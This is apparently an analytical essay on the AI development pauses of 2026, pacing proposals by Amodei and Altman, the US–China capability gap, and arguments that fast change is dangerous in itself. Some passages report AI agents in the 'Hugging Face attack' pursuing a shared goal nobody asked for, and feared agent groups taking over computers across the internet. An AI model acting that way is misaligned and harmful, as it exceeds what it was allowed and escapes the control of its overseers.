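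Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. But he also said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A month earlier, Meta had released another model, Muse Glimmer, for anyone to download, so it cannot recall that model if a danger appears later.

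President Trump opposed a slowdown. In mid-September, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI.

He made that promise on the day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary, can't be enforced in court and doesn't limit speed, so on Gan's analysis the companies still have the same reason to race.

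### How much time did the pauses buy?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, and in September 2026 it estimated the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, so progress had not slowed by early September 2026.

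These scores are weak evidence about the effect of the pauses. OpenAI released Astra before its longer stop in September and before Anthropic's delay. The two-week pause in August came before the release, but two weeks of progress at the usual rate adds only about half a point, and Epoch's score for o1 differs by almost that much between two editions of the index.

Delays can also be compared with the leads that developers fear losing. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. The table below takes "a few months" as three and treats each delay as a complete stop. The last row is the upper end of a waiting period that Amodei would like the law to require.

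| Delay | Progress lost on Epoch's index | Share of a three-month lead | Share of a lead of six to 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 points | 15% | 4–8% |
| Six weeks | 1.6 points | 46% | 12–23% |
| 90 days | 3.5 points | 99% | 25–49% |

By this measure, six weeks is a serious concession to an American rival and a modest one to China. But none of these delays is a complete stop, so the table overstates the time lost. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, although Lifland thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the run can use better methods when it starts.

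The 14-day wait had a larger effect in the same model because it applies again to each new generation. If Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on a model of events that have not happened.

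WSOC-TV reports that the nonprofit METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At twice the speed, a company that lost six full weeks of work would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks. The delay may make Anthropic slower than it would otherwise have been, but not as slow as it was a year earlier.

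### Was it fear, or something else?

A delay alone is not evidence of caution. Google promised its Gemini 3.5 Pro model for June but never released it. Its next flagship arrived more than three months after that date, a longer delay than OpenAI's two weeks or Anthropic's six. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) mentions an overhaul of Google DeepMind and the departure of several leaders of the Gemini project, but no safety concern. If Google had called the delay a precaution, outsiders would have found it hard to contradict the claim.

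OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. No developer described here had paused before the Hugging Face attack, although many of them had been warning of disaster for years. That could mean that general fear has little effect until something goes wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagreed in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), saying that the reason for caution was rapid progress more than any one incident. But the timing suggests that the attack mattered. It probably made disaster seem more likely, in which case the attack and the existing fear both contributed to the pauses.

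OpenAI may also have shelved the release for commercial reasons. Customers do not want a product that does things they have not authorised, so a developer might hold back such a model even if it did not fear catastrophe. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much safety and commercial concerns each contributed to the decision.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence that fear can slow a developer, since Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused it. The company also diverted staff to safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build and run its models, and is now moving more than 100 others.

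But much of the work is security that a company would want anyway. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. This keeps dangerous models away from criminals and hostile states, but it also protects the company's most valuable property from competitors. Large training runs can also start late for technical reasons, and outsiders cannot check whether this one would otherwise have begun on time.

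The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which had raised $81 billion. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster for the company, although one day's trading does not show what they were reacting to. Anthropic also kept releasing products, and had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

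Developers may also be preparing for regulation. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others by the end of September. A company that expects new rules has a reason to adopt the ones it likes and show that they are workable. Amodei says he wants Anthropic's example to influence its rivals and the law.

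The developers probably would not have paused if they had thought their technology harmless. It is much less clear that they would have paused for as long out of fear of a catastrophe, without an incident or a separate benefit to the company.

### Law, agreement or a full stop

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown agents pursuing a goal together in ways nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

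He thought that earlier calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models, he wrote, are far more instructive, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's
- common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries
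- coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on these ideas. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block the training or release of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and would have to improve safety and security before passing certain levels of capability. But Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that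 authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal within hours. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and they would raise those limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

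OpenAI proposes to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors have lower perplexity. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on this measure. That could help rivals pace one another, which in Fudenberg and Koh's models requires them to see each other's internal progress.

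However, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders cannot check. OpenAI's proposal does not set the first limit, name a body to verify compliance or specify a penalty for breaking the rules. It relies on an agreement between companies, whereas Amodei's proposal gives those decisions to the state. OpenAI's own statement shows the weakness of relying on goodwill, since the company says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

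Some critics think both companies are asking for far too little. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project believe many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China.

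The main disagreement is over how long the safety work will take. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a great difference, the American lead over China might provide much of that time. If the work takes many years, no existing lead is long enough, and a slowdown would need China to take part.

The two sides also disagree about what to limit. Amodei would block a model that passed a threshold without enough improvement in safety. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that developers use for AI research, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over whether a model is safe. He does support waiting periods. In his model, if every improvement had to wait 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027, AI that matches the best human AI researchers would arrive about two months later than it would without the wait.

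The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of models would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days, assuming in Anthropic's favour that no progress happens during the waits. Lifland's estimate of about four weeks is for a different milestone, but it is lower partly because it includes the progress that older models and human researchers make during the waits.

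Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He therefore objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer waits until rivals have to do the same. People call his position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have defended it. Gan's model gives some support to each side, because one developer's restraint lowers the risk, but only about a quarter as much as a common rule would.

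Amodei's "race to the top" is the idea that a successful and careful company pushes its competitors to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replied on thezvi that Anthropic also pushes them to build powerful AI sooner. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks it also gives Anthropic more influence. Mowshowitz also reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their secrets. If so, the only measure that both leading companies accepted is weaker than what they agreed to.

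Other critics think the proposals go too far. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and cars. Kahn answered that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Amodei notes that people have accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", or bending the rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control.

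This suspicion fits some of the proposals better than others. Large companies can afford audits and secure computing centres more easily than new ones can, so expensive requirements might protect the large ones from competition. A speed limit at the frontier would instead hold back the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. Some people worry that it would let China catch up too.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

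In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that Chinese AI developers owe part of their speed to American ones. It estimated that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. ChinaTalk therefore considered it too simple to assume, as many people do, that Chinese developers would continue at the same speed and eventually take the lead if American ones slowed down.

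Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a research organisation in Washington, estimated that the Americans should have a lead of about 13 months if each side depended on its own resources. IFP based this estimate on its finding that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past.

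IFP attributes about six and a half months of the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. According to ChinaTalk, this leaves out other benefits of being second. Chinese developers can also use methods that Americans have already shown to work, buy training materials after the price has fallen, read about new techniques and sometimes steal secrets.

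Delaying the release of models would then have a different effect from slowing their development. If American developers kept building but held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between them might hardly change. The delay would allow more testing, but it would not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies.

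A limit on computing power for AI research would slow American developers more directly and shorten their lead. But each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so the lead would shrink by a smaller fraction than the computing power. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power, which is four doublings, gives them a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. By this rough calculation, giving up half of their computing power would shorten the lead by about a quarter.

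ChinaTalk's estimate has several weak points. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which makes the current gap closer to nine months than seven. But if computing power alone would put Chinese developers 13 months behind, then following American work saves them only about four months, instead of six and a half. Either they gain less from American work than IFP thinks, or they would be more than 13 months behind without it. IFP also had little evidence for its distillation estimate, which relies partly on experiments by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

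Chinese developers may also be gaining less from following American ones. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 percent. If such defences work, Chinese developers will already be relying more on themselves, so an American slowdown will hold them back less. ChinaTalk doubts the defences will be enough, since resellers offer access through other countries and users can still see many of a model's actions.

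The American lead is also smaller in some fields than it is on average. Chinese developers are closest to catching up in programming, where they appear to have learned most from American models. AI needs programming skill to attack computer systems and to help build its own successors. If American developers slowed down, the United States might therefore keep its overall lead but lose its lead in programming, the area that matters most for safety.

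Chinese developers could also change their approach. The estimate describes how much they gain from following others while that is cheap, and a government that saw a chance to take the lead might pay for more original research. However, ChinaTalk argues that developers with less computing power have no special advantage in finding better methods, because they can run fewer experiments.

Even if the estimate is right, it supports only a limited slowdown. If American developers stopped, Chinese ones could keep learning from the models already released and might catch up in about seven months. With nothing left to copy, they would probably then advance more slowly, but the United States would have lost its lead. ChinaTalk's figures suggest that, without an agreement, the United States could keep its lead through delays like Anthropic's, but not through the many years of delay that the AI Futures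 Project wants.

Google was also a follower in 2026, and it did not slow down when OpenAI did. This is only weak evidence against ChinaTalk's argument, because Gemini 4 was nearly finished by then and a pause of a few weeks could hardly have affected it. If following matters as much as ChinaTalk thinks, the effect of a slower leader would appear in the models its followers start building afterwards.

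## Why might fast change be dangerous in itself?

The delays of 2026 gave developers and governments a few extra weeks or months. That time is valuable if people cope better with a new technology when it arrives slowly, but otherwise a delay only postpones the same dangers.

Sandberg (2018), like MacAskill and Moorhouse, pointed out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* that speed matters only when some processes speed up more than others.

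### How speed can do harm

When change is fast, institutions may respond too late. In March 2020, Covid-19 infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days, or roughly quadrupling each week, while test results and deaths reflected infections from a week or more earlier. The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, whose forecasts had influenced the decision, later told Parliament that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved deaths. If infections had been doubling once a month, a week's delay would have increased them by less than 20 percent.

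Errors can also spread before anyone notices them. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike then began releasing such updates in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first.

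When change is fast, several crises are more likely to happen at once, leaving governments less attention for each. In the autumn of 1956, Hungarians rose against Soviet control just before Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. The American government, in the last days of a presidential campaign, put much of its effort into stopping its own allies, and on 4 November Soviet tanks moved in to crush the uprising. The United States would probably not have fought for Hungary anyway, but the overlap left Western governments divided and distracted.

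Suppose crises arrive at random and each takes a government a month to handle. The chance that another begins during that month is about 8 percent if crises average one a year, and about 57 percent if they average ten.

A sudden lead can upset the balance between states. In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, warned the foreign minister that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and urged war while Germany could still win. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war that began that summer. But a lead does not always bring war. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union, although a few Americans wanted to. Faster progress makes a lead of any length a bigger advantage. If technology advances at ten times its usual pace, a six-month lead gives a country as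 much advantage as a five-year lead used to.

Finally, people may let machines make decisions that people are too slow to make. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down another 5 or 6 percent within minutes, and prices then recovered almost as quickly. Nobody could have worked out what was happening in time to intervene. In the main futures market, the fall ended after an automatic five-second pause under a rule the exchange had set in advance. People can therefore limit a process too fast for them to follow, but only if they have guessed beforehand how it might fail.

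Traders accept this arrangement because they compete on speed. Sandberg noted that the trader who reacts fastest may take most of the gain, which gives everyone a reason to speed up even when doing so is costly.

### How much a late answer costs

The response lag is the time between a problem appearing and an effective answer being in place. If a problem doubles every D months and the lag is L months, the problem grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during the lag.

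Suppose the response to a problem takes 24 months, which is quick for a major law. A problem that doubles every seven months will have doubled about 3.4 times by then, to about 11 times its original size. One that doubles every four months will have doubled six times, to 64 times its original size.

| Response lag | Growth if the problem doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
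|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 64 times |

The faster pace therefore harms a slow institution much more than a quick one. If an institution takes six months to respond, the faster problem ends up about one and a half times as large as the slower one, and if it takes 24 months, six times as large. The institution would have to respond in under 14 months to keep a problem that doubles every four months from growing more than elevenfold.

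This calculation can mislead in several ways, most importantly because defences may speed up too. If attackers' abilities double every four months and defenders' every five, then over 24 months the attackers improve 64-fold and the defenders about 28-fold, so the attackers' advantage grows by a factor of only about 2.3. If both double every four months, it does not grow at all. But better defences help only once people use them. If an AI system finds software faults in seconds but a hospital takes a year to install the repairs, the hospital remains vulnerable for that year.

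Growth also stops eventually. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a new product runs out of customers. The harm may not double each time the measured quantity does. An AI system that can carry out tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. It may be harmless until it reaches some level of ability and then suddenly become very dangerous.

The type of response also matters. A ban on a poisonous ingredient works about as well for a thousand factories as for ten, but inspectors who must visit each site fall further behind each time the number of factories doubles. People can sometimes start working on a response before the problem appears, which may reduce the lag to almost nothing.

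### A century within a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the decade after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months.

If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. The Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to persuade his submarine's captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo.

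There is some evidence that time affected the outcome of the real Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike on the first day, but six days later he announced a naval blockade instead. His brother Robert, who took part in the discussions, wrote that they would have chosen a much riskier course if forced to decide within 24 hours.

The expected acceleration comes from AI research effort growing much faster than human research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They thought AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once AI matched human researchers, because developers were making models about ten times more efficient to run each year and increasing the computing power for running them about 2.5-fold. If humans and AI contributed equally at the start of a year, their combined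 effort would be about 13 times as large by the end.

Thirteen times the effort would not bring thirteen times the progress, because many questions need experiments as well as thought. The authors expect the most acceleration in mathematics, computer science and the parts of biology that researchers can simulate, and less in particle physics, which needs expensive machines, and drug development, where trials take time. If political timetables stayed the same, a parliament elected for five years would face as much technological change as parliaments used to see in 50 years.

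MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI systems much more capable than people could solve some of the problems caused by rapid change, but that others cannot wait. Some dangers, they argue, will arrive before AI is both capable and trustworthy enough to help. Other problems have solutions that people must start on beforehand, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share the power that advanced AI brings. The agreement to share power should come early because a country or company that already knows it will win has little reason to share.

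The paper therefore proposes that governments spread data centres and chip production among democratic countries, remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using AI, and start designing laws for new subjects, such as the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space. It also proposes that developers build AI tools that help people make decisions together. Most of these proposals aim to help society respond faster rather than to slow the technology.

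The thought experiment illustrates how fast change could be dangerous in itself, but does not prove that it is. It assumes that the same crises would occur and that leaders would face them with no better tools. Faster intelligence and communications might have warned Kennedy earlier, although he would still have needed time to think.

### Machines that outrun their controllers

Sandberg described two kinds of gap that open up when computers become much faster than people. One is the "cybernetic gap" between a fast process and the people who are supposed to control it. If an automated system takes a thousand actions an hour and its supervisor checks it once a day, it can take 24,000 actions before anyone has a chance to stop it.

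Machines can act faster than people can decide what the machines' goals should be, which creates an "ethical gap". Suppose a bank tells a program to reduce unpaid loans, and within an afternoon the program stops lending to an entire district. Human loan officers might have taken years to reach the same result, and customers, journalists or the officers themselves might have objected along the way. The program followed the bank's instructions too quickly for anyone to notice that they were wrong.

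Sandberg pointed out that these gaps also exist within governments, which are mixtures of people and computers, so some parts run much faster than others. He suggested that people may have a limited "change budget" that too much change could exhaust. He also warned that fast decisions are not always better, because they may be based on little data.

Machines can also prevent harm by acting faster than people. Sandberg's examples include the airbag, whose control unit decides within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash whether to inflate it, and the Japanese system that stops trains before an earthquake's waves reach them. In both cases, people know exactly what the machine should do and can test it thousands of times. The danger is greater when people delegate a decision because they lack time to understand it.

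AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to stopping a car. Even perfect brakes do not help until the driver reacts. According to the British Highway Code, a car at 30 miles per hour travels 9 metres while the driver reacts and another 14 while braking. At 60 miles per hour, those distances rise to 18 and 55 metres.

The argument has four steps:

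- Advanced AI may bring very rapid changes in technology and society.
- People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change leaves them with less control.
- Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in deciding what happens.
- A future that people do not choose is likely to be bad for them.

The last two steps are the most doubtful. Very fast events can leave people some control, as the trading pause of 2010 shows. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much deliberate steering has helped civilisation survive. If societies survive mainly through habits and institutions that correct mistakes without an overall plan, losing the ability to steer may do less harm than the argument supposes. The last step also depends on what replaces human choice. Machines that reliably did what people wanted might produce a good future quickly,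 so the argument is most convincing to those who doubt that developers can build such machines.

### How fast is AI advancing?

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data. METR gives AI models tasks that skilled people have also done, and records how long the people took. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This does not mean the model can work alone for two hours.

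METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. METR had suspected a faster trend since 2024, doubling every three to five months, but only six models supported it. An update in January 2026 confirmed that the trend had become much faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months, or eightfold growth a year.

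The measure has become less reliable as models have improved. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. In November, METR reported results on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

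Progress also depends on the kind of task. Developers can train models most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A fast trend on checkable tasks may therefore overstate how quickly AI will transform work that depends on judgement.

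Company records support this caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks writing code to run finished models. On these tasks, their 50 percent horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is probably below four hours. That is far shorter than the horizon METR measured for Mythos Preview, although the models and tasks differ.

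In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He adds that the gap is widening, because the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than in forecasts based on METR's trend.

But OpenAI's figures also show fast progress on the tasks that its agents can complete about a quarter of the time. In March, the agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they did better than that on tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at that rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Real work seems to lag well behind the benchmarks, but it is also changing quickly.

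### How much does AI speed up its own development?

If AI helps to build better AI, the pace of change may rise. The most detailed outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying test scores for unreleased models, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

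Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have a clear description and a result that someone can grade. METR, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and thought that AI's help probably explained most of it.

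METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, Anthropic would still work at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The estimated speed-up depends on how one analyses the tests. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores for the company's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that a slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may make the later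 rise look larger than it was.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls. They said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People often misjudge their own productivity, but even if the figure is accurate, the company could be moving only twice as fast. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. The unchanged work might include waiting for training runs to finish or deciding which experiment to try next.

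METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it was not confident.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it free use of their models.

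The episode also illustrates a response lag. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. A problem that doubles every four months almost doubles in that time, before any government has begun to respond.

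If a problem grows with AI's abilities, doubling the pace of progress makes a delay in solving it much more harmful. Halving the doubling time squares the factor by which the problem grows during a given delay. A problem that would have grown about 11-fold in 24 months would instead grow about 116-fold.

### Is speed the cause, or the technology?

Critics can object that the argument is circular, because its examples of the dangers of rapid change are weapons, epidemics and machines that nobody can control, which would be dangerous at any pace. On this view, people should worry about particular technologies rather than the speed of change. AI Impacts raises a related objection, that the argument seems to justify concern about a wide range of technologies and may not help to identify the dangerous ones.

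One way to see the danger of speed itself is to compare fast and slow releases of the same technology. CrowdStrike's faulty update would have crashed any machine that received it. If the company had first sent it to a thousand computers, engineers could have seen those crash and withdrawn the update before it reached millions more.

The same comparison works for a series of inventions. Suppose ten inventions each carry a 1 percent chance of disaster a year until a team of experts makes it safe, which takes two years per invention. If one arrives every ten years, the team finishes each before the next appears. The inventions are unsafe for 20 years in total, so the cumulative hazard is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is about 18 percent.

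If an invention arrives every year instead, the team falls behind. It makes the first invention safe two years after it arrives, the second after three years, and the tenth after 11. The waiting times add up to 65 years, and the chance of disaster rises to about 48 percent, even though the inventions are the same.

However, the example also supports part of the objection. With enough teams to work on all the inventions at once, each would again be unsafe for only two years, and the chance of disaster would return to 18 percent. The extra danger comes from having too few experts to keep up with the faster pace. If none of the inventions could cause a disaster, their speed would not matter. Smartphones reached more than half of American adults within about six years of the first iPhone without causing a catastrophe, although people still argue about their effects on children.

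Fast change therefore makes dangerous technologies more dangerous when the ability to respond does not keep up. A society might fail to manage several at once that it could have managed one at a time, although this does not show which technologies are dangerous. There is much less support for the stronger claim that rapid change would destroy social order even if every invention were harmless. The example also leaves open whether slower change is safer overall, since faster change can shorten exposure to state hazards, the risks that build up the longer a society stays in a given condition.

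### Fast changes that people managed

Rapid change has also ended well in some cases. American factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and about 96,000 in 1944. Car makers switched to making weapons within months, and the country did not fall into disorder.

The response to Covid-19 is a more recent example. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine on 2 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years. Companies saved time by running trials in parallel and starting to manufacture doses before they had the results. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid-19 vaccines had prevented between 14 and 20 million deaths in their first year of use.

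These cases show that people can greatly shorten the response lag when they agree on the danger and spend enough money. But scientists had studied related viruses and the new vaccine technology for years, so they had done much of the work before the problem appeared. Even this record response took almost 11 months, during which the disease caused about 1.5 million known deaths.

Wartime production had its failures too. About 15,000 American airmen died in accidents during training at home. Shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty cargo ships, many in a matter of weeks. Some of the hulls cracked in cold water, and a few ships broke in two. Engineers reinforced the hulls and later learned much more about how steel becomes brittle. They could do this because each failure destroyed at most one ship, whereas a fault that destroyed the whole fleet at once would have left no time for improvements.

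Central direction does not make rapid change safe either. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, China's leaders tried to industrialise the country within a few years. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain that people needed to eat. Tens of millions died in the famine that followed. Bad policy and fear of telling the truth were at least as much to blame as speed, but because change was so fast, the same mistakes spread across the country before leaders admitted them.

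In the two successful cases, governments chose the goal and knew roughly what success would look like. People did most of the work, so the pace could not far exceed what other people could follow. The acceleration MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would lack that limit, because machines would do much of the research. These cases are therefore better evidence that people can respond quickly to a known problem than that they could keep up with many unfamiliar ones.

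## Could going faster lower the total risk?

Slower progress is not always safer, because it prolongs exposure to state hazards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that people who want humanity to survive should usually welcome faster progress across technology as a whole. Aschenbrenner published a first version of the argument in 2020.

### Less time at each dangerous level

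In the simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Some inventions raise it, as nuclear weapons did, and others lower it, as vaccines do. The world passes through the same levels in the same order at any speed. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk accumulated there.

Suppose the world needs 50 years to get through a dangerous stage of technological development, with a state hazard of 2 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 50 × 0.02 = 1, which gives a 63 percent chance of disaster. At double speed, this stage takes 25 years, so the cumulative hazard falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster to 39 percent.

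If the hazard rate never falls far enough, disaster eventually comes at any speed. If it does, faster progress brings the safer years closer. So in this model, faster progress never reduces humanity's chance of surviving in the long run, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. A permanent halt is the worst choice, because the danger then continues forever. At a constant hazard rate of 2 percent a year, the chance of lasting 200 years is less than 2 percent.

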